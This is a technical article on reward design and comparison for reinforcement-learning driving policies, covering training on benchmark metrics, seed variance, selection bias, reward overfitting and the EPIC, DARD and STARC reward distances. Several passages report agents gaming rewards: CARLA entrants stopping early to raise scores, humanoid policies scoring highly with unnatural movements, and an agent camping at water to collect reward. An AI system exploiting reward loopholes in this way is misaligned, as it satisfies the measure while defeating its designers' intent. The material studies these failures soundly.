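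FactorDrive, a model that reasons in words before it plans a path, is a typical example. Huang, She and colleagues (2026), in *Factor Drive*, first trained it on human driving, then selected 4,910 NAVSIM training scenes in which it scored below 80 out of 100. In these scenes they rewarded it for PDMS, for staying close to the human's path, and for answering in the right format. Its PDMS on the test scenes rose from 88.4 to 91.0. For nuScenes, a benchmark that measures collisions and distance from the human's path, they trained a separate model with a reward based on distance. That model had the smallest average distance of the methods compared. Its collision rate, which the reward left out, was the second-lowest, though the gap was tiny (0.08% against 0.06% for the best).

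The argument for this practice is that the reward matches the goal. If PDMS measures what people want from a car, training on any other reward risks teaching the car something else. The designer also has no weights to adjust by hand. Jaeger's group accepted a weaker form of the argument when it required that a perfect drive earn both the maximum reward and the maximum benchmark score.

The argument against training on the test metric is that the test no longer checks the reward. A separate metric can reveal a loophole in the reward, because exploiting it raises the car's return but not its score. When the reward and the metric are the same, exploiting a loophole raises both. CARLA's entrants found that stopping early raised their scores, and a car trained directly on the 2.0 Driving Score would have had the same incentive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriveReward* that PDMS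 still gives a high score to a car that drives safely straight on when it should merge right onto a side road. PDMS also has no term for red lights. FactorDrive's gain of 2.6 points therefore shows that training on PDMS raises PDMS, but gives no evidence that PDMS is a better reward than some alternative.

### Do these cars do worse on other measures?

Sometimes they do worse even on the score they were trained on. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a model trained on human driving and trains it further with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several plans for the same scene and makes the better ones more likely. One version uses the NAVSIM v2 score as its reward. This score extends PDMS with lane keeping and more comfort terms, and adds driving direction and traffic lights to the conditions that can reduce it to zero. Another version maximizes only the weighted average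 and treats collisions, drivable area and driving direction as constraints. It increases the weight of each constraint while fewer than 99% of plans satisfy it. The test used hard scenes, first real ones and then synthetic ones that required the car to correct its course. The last three columns cover the real scenes.

| Training | Score, real | Score, synthetic | No at-fault collision | Progress | Distance from human path |
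|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 2.5 m |
| Score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 6.9 m |
| Conditions as constraints | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 3.4 m |

A metric can be a reasonable statement of the goal and still be a poor reward. Training on the score made the car faster but less safe, and the score itself fell. The paper attributes this to the multiplication. When every sampled plan breaks some condition, all of them earn zero, so the reward doesn't show which was least bad. That explains why the car might fail to improve, but not obviously why it got worse. Perhaps faster driving rarely broke a condition in the ordinary training scenes but did so more often in the hard ones. FactorDrive's reward, which did raise its score, also favored staying near the human's path, and this may have kept the car from drifting so far.

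Published rankings also change between benchmarks. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, a planner called EvaDrive has the highest PDMS, 94.9, just above human drivers' 94.8. On NAVSIM v2 it scores 86.3, tied for second-lowest of 11 policies. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with reactive traffic, its Driving Score of 65 is the second-lowest of 11. These policies differ in their networks and training data as well as their rewards, so it is unclear why the rankings change. The NAVSIM v2 ranking is particularly unreliable. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that one policy scores 87.2 with the original scoring code and 90.4 with the corrected version, a difference almost as large as the spread among the 11 policies.

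Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They started with one model trained on human driving, trained a separate copy further with each of three rewards, and tested the copies on Bench2Drive. The first reward used a neural network's estimate of PDMS, the second calculated PDMS exactly, and the third added terms for following navigation commands and obeying traffic rules.

| Training | Driving Score | Routes completed successfully (%) | Comfort |
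|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| Estimated PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Exact PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Exact PDMS plus commands and rules | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

The improvement in Driving Score supports using PDMS as a reward, because Driving Score is a different metric and counts infractions that PDMS leaves out. But comfort fell by about two-thirds under exact PDMS, even though PDMS contains a comfort term. Chen's team notes elsewhere that nearly every path in its NAVSIM-based data passes the PDMS comfort test. If nearly every plan also passed during training, the comfort term would have done almost nothing to encourage smoother driving, while the progress and safety terms continued to change how the car drove. The model trained with the broadest reward has the best Driving Score and the worst comfort of the four, so a researcher who reported only one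 of these measures could call that reward the best or the worst.

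## How are several reward functions compared by training, and why is the result hard to trust?

Once researchers have chosen a metric, they can compare reward functions by training cars with each one and seeing which cars score highest. In the standard experiment, they keep the simulator, traffic, observations, network, learning algorithm and amount of training the same for every reward. They train several policies per reward, each with a different seed, and test them all on the same routes. Charraut's team compared V-Max's three rewards this way, with three seeds each. Jaeger and colleagues used five seeds in most of their CARLA experiments.

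Testing each policy more often cannot replace training with more seeds. Suppose that policies trained with different seeds vary in quality with a standard deviation of 7 points on a 100-point benchmark, and that repeated tests of the same policy vary by 3 points. With five seeds and three tests each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7^2}{5} + \frac{3^2}{5 \times 3}} \approx 3.2$$

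Running a hundred tests per policy only lowers it to 3.1, while training ten policies instead of five lowers it to 2.3.

It is also not always clear whether a setting belongs to the reward function or to "everything else". The Roach reward ends a drive when the car strays 3.5 m from its route, while the CaRL reward allows 30 m. Imposing one limit on both changes at least one of the reward functions, but if researchers keep both limits, the two cars practise in different situations.

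*Development of a Simulator for Prototyping Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Cars* (2022), an early comparison of rewards for driving, shows how much depends on their design. It adapts a simulator from an online course so that researchers can try out rewards quickly. The car keeps its accelerator fully down, with a limit of 20 km/h, and learns only to steer. In the first of three set-ups, modelled on the 2017 CARLA paper, the car earns a reward for finishing a task such as driving straight to a hill. The second rewards it for each new tile of road it reaches, and the third adds a penalty of 0.01 for driving off the road.

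The car with the off-road penalty earned the most reward. The car with only the tile reward learned to pass two checkpoints and then leave the road, and the car with task rewards ended up driving into a wall or the central divider. But the researchers trained each set-up with only one seed. They also changed the reset system for stuck cars along with the reward, so the resets may explain part of the improvement over the first set-up.

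They also judged the cars by the reward earned rather than by a separate metric. This is a smaller problem than it might seem for the off-road penalty, because the penalty can only lower a car's total. If the totals are on the same scale, a car that earns more despite the penalty must also have earned more from the tiles.

### What a comparison costs

Jaeger's group needed about 22 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train a policy for 10 million steps in CARLA. If a V-Max run takes 12 to 48 GPU-hours, meaning hours on one graphics processor, then comparing 20 reward functions with three seeds each takes

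$$20 \times 3 \times (12 \text{ to } 48) = 720 \text{ to } 2{,}880 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A researcher may also want to know whether the same reward function wins under five settings of the learning algorithm in each of three simulators. That multiplies the computing time by 15, to between 10,800 and 43,200 GPU-hours if all runs take equally long. On one GPU, the experiment would take between 15 months and almost five years.

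Comparing rewards by training takes far more compute when each run is longer. The final CaRL policy for CARLA took a week to train on eight A100 GPUs, or 1,344 GPU-hours. At that rate, training 20 rewards with three seeds each would occupy the same eight GPUs for 60 weeks. Even with one reward, the CaRL team trained only three seeds instead of its usual five.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

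Trying many reward functions creates a statistical problem as well as a large bill. Suppose ten reward functions are equally good, and the scores under each vary by 7 points between seeds, as they did for the Roach reward in one of Jaeger's experiments. An average over five seeds then has a standard error of $7/\sqrt{5} \approx 3.1$ points. Some of the ten averages will be too high by luck and others too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten averages is expected to lie 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

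$$1.54 \times \frac{7}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.8$$

The winner therefore appears to be about 4.8 points better than average, although all ten rewards are equally good. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is twice as large, nearly 10 points. The next table gives the winner's expected advantage for other numbers of rewards and seeds, again assuming equally good rewards.

| Rewards compared | 3 seeds each | 5 seeds each | 10 seeds each |
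|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

Retraining the winning reward function with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of how good it is, because luck in the first runs doesn't carry over. This takes little compute compared with the original experiment, since it involves only one reward function, or perhaps the best two or three.

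Confirming a small difference between two rewards takes many training runs. A researcher would need about 48 seeds for each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level. At 22 hours a run, that is more than 2,000 GPU-hours, so most published comparisons have little chance of detecting a difference this small.

### When the learner picks the winner

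Even a large and repeatable difference between two rewards may hold for only one version of the learning algorithm. In the mini-batch experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, described earlier, the Roach reward scored 34 points and the CaRL reward 21 with mini-batches of 256 steps, but with mini-batches of 1,024 steps the CaRL reward scored 38 and the Roach reward 2.

A researcher who used only a mini-batch size of 256 would have concluded that the Roach reward was 13 points better, while one who used only 1,024 would have concluded that it was 36 points worse. The 13-point lead is about 2.2 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The 36-point deficit is more than 20 times its standard error. The reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the effect of changing the mini-batch size differs between the rewards by 49 points, about eight standard errors.

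When each reward is trained with the mini-batch size that works better for it, the CaRL reward leads by only 4 points, 38 to 34. With five seeds each and standard deviations of 3 and 7, the standard error of that difference is 3.4, so the lead could easily be noise. The experiment gives strong evidence that the two rewards need different mini-batch sizes, but almost no evidence about which reward is better when each is trained with the right size.

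Jaeger's group suspects that larger mini-batches smooth the updates, making the algorithm more likely to get stuck at a local optimum. But the group enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the network received only a quarter as many updates. The Roach policy that had not yet learned to steer may have needed more updates. The CaRL reward did better despite the same reduction, so fewer updates do not hurt every reward.

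Other settings mattered just as much. Roach's original version of PPO performs 960 small updates on each batch of driving data before collecting more. A standard set of values developed for Atari games uses 16 updates per batch, and its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 25 times as high. The next table shows how these settings affected the Driving Score with the reward unchanged.

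| Training settings for the Roach reward | Driving Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 22 ± 14 |
| Original, with the Atari learning rate | 2 ± 1 |
| Atari | 33 ± 10 |
| Atari, with mini-batches of 1,024 | 2 ± 2 |

The Atari settings also cut the training time from 32 hours to 22. The score then rose from 33 to 34, without retraining, when the car took the average of the policy's distribution over actions at test time instead of the most likely action.

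In CaRL's headline result, the final policy scored 42 points more than Roach, but Roach had its original settings and 10 million steps of training. Better settings account for 12 of the 42 points. Changing the reward and the mini-batch size together added 4, and a few adjustments to the network and training added about 3. A wider view of the road lowered the score by 10 points at first, and then training on 30 times as much driving, with mini-batches of 16,384, added 33.

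That last step is still partly due to the reward, because training on so much data in a reasonable time requires large mini-batches, and the Roach reward failed with mini-batches of even 1,024. But the 42 points reflect the whole training recipe. Putting the CaRL reward into an otherwise unchanged system would probably not produce a gain of that size, and might produce a loss.

### Tuning the learner for every reward

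If different rewards need different learners, it would be fairer to tune the algorithm separately for each reward. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) studied how closely the reward and the algorithm's hyperparameters depend on each other. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, that researchers choose before training.

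For Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task described earlier, Dierkes and colleagues paired one hyperparameter with one reward weight at a time. They tried 100 values of each and trained every combination with ten seeds, for a total of 100,000 training runs per pair. The best weight for distance from the landing pad varied greatly with the hyperparameters. The best weight for speed varied less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed and was mostly near zero, so that term was probably unnecessary. Sometimes a small change in a weight determined whether training succeeded, and the weight at which this happened depended on the hyperparameter.

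They then used an automatic search to tune the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both. The next table gives the median result of five searches. They trained the best settings from each search with ten new seeds, which avoids the selection effect described above.

| Task and algorithm | Default values | Reward weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO (landing time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
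| Lunar Lander, SAC (landing time, lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Four-legged robot, PPO (distance) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid robot, PPO (distance) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid robot, SAC (distance) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Robot arm wiping a table, SAC (dirt removed, at most 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On the humanoid task, tuning the hyperparameters helped PPO more than tuning the reward weights did. With SAC, tuning the reward weights helped more, and new weights alone raised the distance by 61%. Tuning both gave the best result with each algorithm. A researcher who used only PPO might conclude that the reward weights hardly matter for this task.

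On the simpler tasks, tuning both the reward weights and the hyperparameters generally brought no further improvement, and for the four-legged robot with PPO it did slightly worse than tuning the hyperparameters alone. None of the tasks involved driving. The searches also adjusted only the weights of an existing reward, so they don't show how much the choice of reward terms depends on the learner, though the CaRL experiment suggests the dependence can be strong.

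Separate tuning also takes a lot of computation. Each of the SAC searches used as much computation as 80 full training runs. At 12 to 48 GPU-hours a run, tuning V-Max this way for one reward function would take 960 to 3,840 GPU-hours, more than the whole 20-reward comparison above. Every reward function would also need the same amount of tuning, because the one with the most attempts has the best chance of a lucky result.

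### Rewards that fit only one learner

Knox's team warned that tuning a reward by trial and error may produce one that suits only a single algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and they tested for it in a setting simple enough to try thousands of rewards.

Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers allowed nine values for each number and removed combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions.

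They trained ten agents per reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. Then they changed one hyperparameter and trained the agents again. They compared the two resulting rankings of the rewards using Kendall's $\tau$, which has the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient above and is about 0 if two rankings are unrelated.

| What changed | Kendall's $\tau$ |
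|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.07 means that the two rankings put about 53.5% of all pairs of reward functions in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, which looks like a sensible description of the task. Over 1,000 runs at each setting, its average score was about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

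Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, the last three of which use neural networks. Training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes, so they tested only 107 reward functions, all written by people in a separate part of the study. PPO and A2C, which are closely related, had a $\tau$ of 0.25. For the other five pairs, $\tau$ was between −0.08 and 0.13.

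The most extreme case also illustrates the selection effect. In the first ten runs, one reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers chose it because of this difference and trained with it 30 more times using each algorithm. The new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but almost half of it had disappeared.

The low correlations probably overstate how much the final behaviour depends on the learner. The score counts success throughout training, so a reward that leads slowly to perfect behaviour ranks below one that leads quickly to mediocre behaviour. Chance differences between runs also change the order of rewards of similar quality, perhaps substantially with ten runs per reward. The correlation between two batches of runs with the same learner would be a useful baseline, since even that would be below 1. The results also come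 from a single grid world. Repeating the Q-learning experiment with 12-hour driving runs would take more than 600,000 GPU-hours for each learner setting.

### How experts overfit

To see whether people run into this problem in practice, Booth's team gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to solve the food-and-water task. The participants could choose the reward, the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and they tried about four reward functions each. The team then trained agents with all of these rewards, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN.

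A participant's final reward function counted as overfitted if an earlier one they had discarded scored at least 20,000 points higher with any of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed had overfitted. One participant discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

The test is rather strict. If a participant tried four rewards, the final choice was compared with the three discarded ones under each of three algorithms, so it had to pass nine comparisons. Some of the failures may be due to noise, or to one algorithm that the participant never intended to use. Still, overfitting can distort tests of an algorithm's components. If researchers tune a reward for an algorithm, remove one component and see the score fall, they cannot tell whether the component is useful in general or helps only with that reward.

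Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most participants had ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers accordingly, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One of them gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy was to stay at the water and collect that reward indefinitely. Many of the failing rewards worked when food and water were close together, so a designer who tested only those layouts would have missed the fault.

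Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one that specifies the task and one that serves as a setting to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers could then adapt the second to each algorithm and still judge all the results by the first.

### Trial and error by language model

Since then, researchers have begun to use language models for the trial and error. The model writes a reward function as code, a program trains a policy with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under the same training budgets and with shared code, so that differences in implementation do not determine the result. The tasks involve simulated robots, not driving.

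In one example, a language model wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button. After a million training steps with PPO, the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The best reward was then kept, and the model was prompted to improve it. Picking the highest of eight scores has the same bias as picking the best of ten driving rewards, and repeating this step in every round can build on lucky results.

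Under matched conditions, the six methods performed much more alike than their differences in design would suggest. One called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the others was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices from earlier work and from their own ideas, using three methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

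- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- letting the model see its last four attempts

If all 30 choices were useless, about one would still look clearly helpful by chance with 95% confidence intervals. Four did, which is more than expected, but any one of them could still be a fluke.

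The researchers then built a new method by trying 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks. This risks the selection effect, because the best of 24 combinations may only suit those four tasks. So they ranked the methods again without any task they had used during development, and the new method still beat the one it was based on. Driving researchers could guard against overfitting in the same way by choosing a reward function using some routes or towns and reporting its score on others.

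Even with matched budgets, a comparison can select a reward that produces unwanted behaviour, because the metric can still score that behaviour highly. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine movements unnatural. A hand-written program that made the robot hop along facing backwards earned a comparable score.

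### Eleven rewards in one driving simulator

*DriveVLM-RL* runs the standard experiment on driving at a larger scale than most. It retrains 11 earlier methods in one CARLA set-up, with the same observations, network and hyperparameters and three seeds each, and compares them with its own. Four of the earlier methods use rewards written by people, two use rewards written by a language model, and five use a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a sentence. The paper's own reward, for example, favours images that match "the road is clear with no car accidents". When a pedestrian, cyclist or animal appears, a larger model also describes the danger in words.

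The next table gives averages at the end of training. It leaves out three of the image-based rewards, under which the cars completed less than one route per episode.

| Reward | Routes per episode | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a collision (%) | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only, SAC | 0.26 | 14 | 8.3 | 130.77 |
| Speed, lane position, steering and collisions, SAC | 2.28 | 561 | 29.3 | 2.71 |
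| Progress, overtaking and collisions, PPO | 0.75 | 67 | 40.3 | 34.71 |
| Smooth driving, PPO | 2.42 | 672 | 81.7 | 1.66 |
| REvolve | 2.78 | 910 | 76.7 | 1.18 |
| REvolve, automatic version | 3.65 | 1,284 | 93.0 | 0.81 |
| Match with a goal sentence | 0.51 | 53 | 2.4 | 42.73 |
| Match with a safe and a dangerous sentence | 2.77 | 807 | 40.7 | 1.50 |
| The researchers' own | 3.97 | 1,347 | 19.0 | 1.61 |

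Which reward ranks best depends on the measure. The reward based on a single goal sentence has the fewest episodes with a collision, but its car averages 1.5 km/h. The automatic version of REvolve has the fewest collisions per kilometre but the most episodes with a collision, partly because a car that drives further has more chances to hit something. The researchers' own reward has the longest distance and the most routes, with far fewer collision episodes than the other rewards whose cars drive a lot.

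The method of averaging can also change the ranking. If an episode contains at most one collision, dividing the share of episodes with a collision by the average distance gives 0.14 collisions per kilometre for the researchers' own reward and 0.72 for automatic REvolve. The published figures, 1.61 and 0.81, reverse that order. The researchers may have calculated a rate for each episode and then averaged the rates. A crash after 10 metres would then count as 100 collisions per kilometre, and a few early crashes could dominate the result. Another possible explanation is that some episodes contained many collisions.

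Three seeds are too few to separate the leaders on progress. Cars trained with the researchers' own reward completed 3.97 ± 1.41 routes and those trained with automatic REvolve completed 3.65 ± 0.44, a difference well within the variation across seeds. The evidence on collisions is stronger. The 19.0% collision rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, while the closest competitor that makes much progress, the weighted sum trained with SAC, has a rate of 29.3% with a standard deviation of 5 points.

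The experiment also mixes the effect of the reward with that of the algorithm. The researchers trained some of the older rewards with SAC and others with PPO, so the difference between, for instance, the weighted sum and the smooth-driving reward could come from either. They also gave every method the same hyperparameters, and the CaRL experiment shows that fixed settings can make a good reward perform very badly. The REvolve rewards were at a further disadvantage because the researchers took the best reward function from the earlier work instead of running REvolve's search again in their own simulator. The comparison therefore tests how well one finished reward transfers, and provides little evidence about the method that produced it.

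In a test on ten routes that the cars had not driven in training, the researchers' own reward had the highest success rate. Its average speed at impact was 1.75 km/h, against 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier method based on a vision-language model. These speeds cannot be compared with the much lower ones recorded during training, where every step without a collision counts as zero. The researchers overlook this when they discuss the reward for progress and overtaking. They take its training average of 0.04 km/h as a sign that the car only touches things very gently, but a single crash at 20 km/h in 500 steps would give the same average.

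## Can reward functions be compared mathematically, without training?

Training a car with every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the learner's settings and chance as well as on the reward. A reward distance avoids both problems by comparing two reward functions directly. The researcher computes both rewards on the same set of driving steps, then calculates one number that measures how differently they rank behaviour. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers three such distances, called EPIC, DARD and STARC.

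### Why subtracting the formulas fails

The obvious method is to subtract one reward from the other on every step and average the differences. To see why this fails, suppose a car has only two states, stopped and moving, and can choose either one at each step. The discount factor is 0.9. Reward $R_1$ pays 1 whenever the car arrives in "moving". Reward $R_2$ is twice $R_1$ plus potential-based shaping, with a potential $\Phi$ of 5 for "moving" and 0 for "stopped":

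$$R_2(s, s') = 2R_1(s, s') + 0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Setting off earns 1 under $R_1$ and $2 + 4.5 = 6.5$ under $R_2$. Stopping earns 0 under $R_1$ and −5 under $R_2$. Despite these large differences, the best policy under both rewards is to set off and keep moving. Doubling a reward doubles every policy's return, which keeps the policies in the same order, and the shaping theorem described earlier shows that the added terms don't change the order either.

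Subtraction can also miss a real difference. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 per metre are very close, but the first favours driving and the second favours staying parked.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore call two rewards equivalent if some positive number $\lambda$ and some potential $\Phi$ satisfy

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F$$

where $F$ is the shaping that $\Phi$ produces, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies wherever the car starts and however the environment responds to its actions.

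### EPIC step by step

Gleave's group designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to give equivalent rewards a distance of zero. The calculation begins by converting each reward to a canonical form, a standard version without shaping:

$$C = r + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$, $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving $s$ when both the action and the next state are random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over all states. The formula takes the reward for a step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term is a constant. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every reward for leaving $s$, and therefore from their average $m(s)$, so subtracting $m(s)$ from the step's reward cancels $\Phi(s)$. The potential of $s'$ cancels similarly.

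In the example, all four transitions are equally likely. Under $R_2$, the average reward for leaving "stopped" is 3.25, the average for leaving "moving" is −1.75, and the overall average is 0.75. The canonical reward for setting off is therefore

$$6.5 + 0.9 \times (-1.75) - 3.25 - 0.9 \times 0.75 = 1$$

| Transition | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Canonical $R_1$ | Canonical $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped to stopped | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
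| Stopped to moving | 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moving to stopped | 0 | −5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Moving to moving | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The shaping has gone, and canonical $R_2$ is exactly twice canonical $R_1$. To remove the remaining difference in scale, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. The distance is

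$$D = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \rho}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The original rewards have a correlation of 0.79, which would give a distance of about 0.32. The canonical rewards have a correlation of 1, so the EPIC distance is 0. Opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, not 0.5.

Two reward functions can have the same best policy even when the EPIC distance between them is above zero. Suppose $R_3$ gives the same reward as $R_1$ but subtracts 1 whenever the car sets off or stops, as a crude comfort term. Its EPIC distance from $R_1$ is 0.38, but the best policy under both is to set off and keep moving. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) describes this as a limitation of EPIC.

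Gleave and colleagues see it as an advantage, because the difference may matter in another environment. If traffic forces a moving car to stop in more than half of all steps, the best policy under $R_1$ is still to set off every time, but under $R_3$ it is to stay put. The researchers give a similar example on a small grid, where two rewards have the same best route if the agent always moves as intended. If it sometimes slips, the best route under one of the rewards takes a detour away from a penalised "cliff". The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

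### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a designer wants the behaviour that $R_A$ describes but trains with $R_B$. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the regret, which is the return that the designer loses, measured by $R_A$, by using the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best one for $R_A$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

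Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reward, and $K$ accounts for gaps in the data used to compute the distance. Each step must be at most $K$ times as common under either best policy as it is in that data. As the distance approaches zero, so does the regret, even in an untested environment.

For ordinary distances, the limit is very loose. In the two-state example, $K$ is 4, because a car that keeps moving repeats one of four equally likely transitions. If we measure the size of $R_1$ by its root mean square, 0.71, the limit is about 450 times the distance. But no two policies in the example can differ in return by more than 10, so the limit is useful only when the distance is below about 0.02. Realistic driving has many more possible steps, which would make $K$ much larger.

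EPIC did better in experiments than this calculation might suggest. Gleave's group used several methods to learn a reward for steering a point around a wall to a goal, then trained policies with the learned rewards. Two of these rewards had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Their policies earned −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 earned by training on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies that earned −27 and −31. When the researchers moved the wall and trained again, the two distant rewards still did far worse.

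The calculation is also fast. For a simpler task, Gleave and colleagues computed the EPIC distances between a set of hand-written rewards in less than two hours, and a rougher version took 17 seconds.

### Steps that physics forbids

EPIC averages rewards over random next states, so many of the steps it includes are impossible. A car might be on a motorway and, a tenth of a second later, parked across town. A reward for distance covered would count several kilometres in that one step. If the reward is a neural network trained on real driving, its output for such a step is arbitrary.

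Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, answer this objection with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It replaces the random states with states that the car could actually reach:

$$C_T = r + \gamma\,m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\,q(s, s')$$

Here $m_T(s)$ is the average reward for leaving $s$ towards states that can follow it, and $q(s, s')$ is the average reward for steps from the states that can follow $s$ to the states that can follow $s'$. A simulator or a learned model of the environment supplies these states. The final term may still pair states that cannot follow one another, but they are close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

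Wulfe's group at the Toyota Research Institute tested the two distances on two tasks. In one, which has some features of traffic, an agent heads for a goal among randomly bouncing balls. In the other, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. The table shows distances from the true reward, computed on data from random actions. The returns are measured by the true reward and averaged over five seeds.

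| Reward used for training | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward plus shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped reward, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Network trained on reward values | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
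| Network trained on preferences between short runs | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In the third row, the noise affects only steps that can never happen, so it cannot change the agent's behaviour. Yet the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is almost as large as an unrelated reward's would be. For the robot arm, the preference-trained network is also slightly closer to the true reward by EPIC than the network trained on reward values, although its policy earned less than half as much.

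DARD puts the two networks in the right order on both tasks. But for the arm, its distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls from 82.3 to 32.8. A designer could not have predicted a drop that large from the distance alone.

DARD works less well when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in a learned reward can then dominate the comparison. In the wall task from the EPIC paper, Wulfe and colleagues measured a DARD distance of 0.195 for a learned reward, against an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made the time steps five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006.

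Driving simulators could have the same problem. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about a metre in a tenth of a second, and accelerating or braking at 3 m/s² changes that by only 1.5 cm. A progress reward therefore hardly depends on the car's action in any single step, though a collision penalty can.

### What STARC adds

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC and DARD both miss one way rewards can be equivalent. Suppose braking on an icy road leads to a clean stop half the time and a skid the other half. A reward of 2 for the stop and 0 for the skid has the same average as a reward of 1 for either, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically as long as those odds hold.

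Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that remove this difference as well as shaping and scale. One way to compute the canonical form is

$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s, a, S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{S'}$ means the average over the states $S'$ that can follow when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. In the two-state example, this canonical form gives the same numbers as EPIC's, so the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is again zero.
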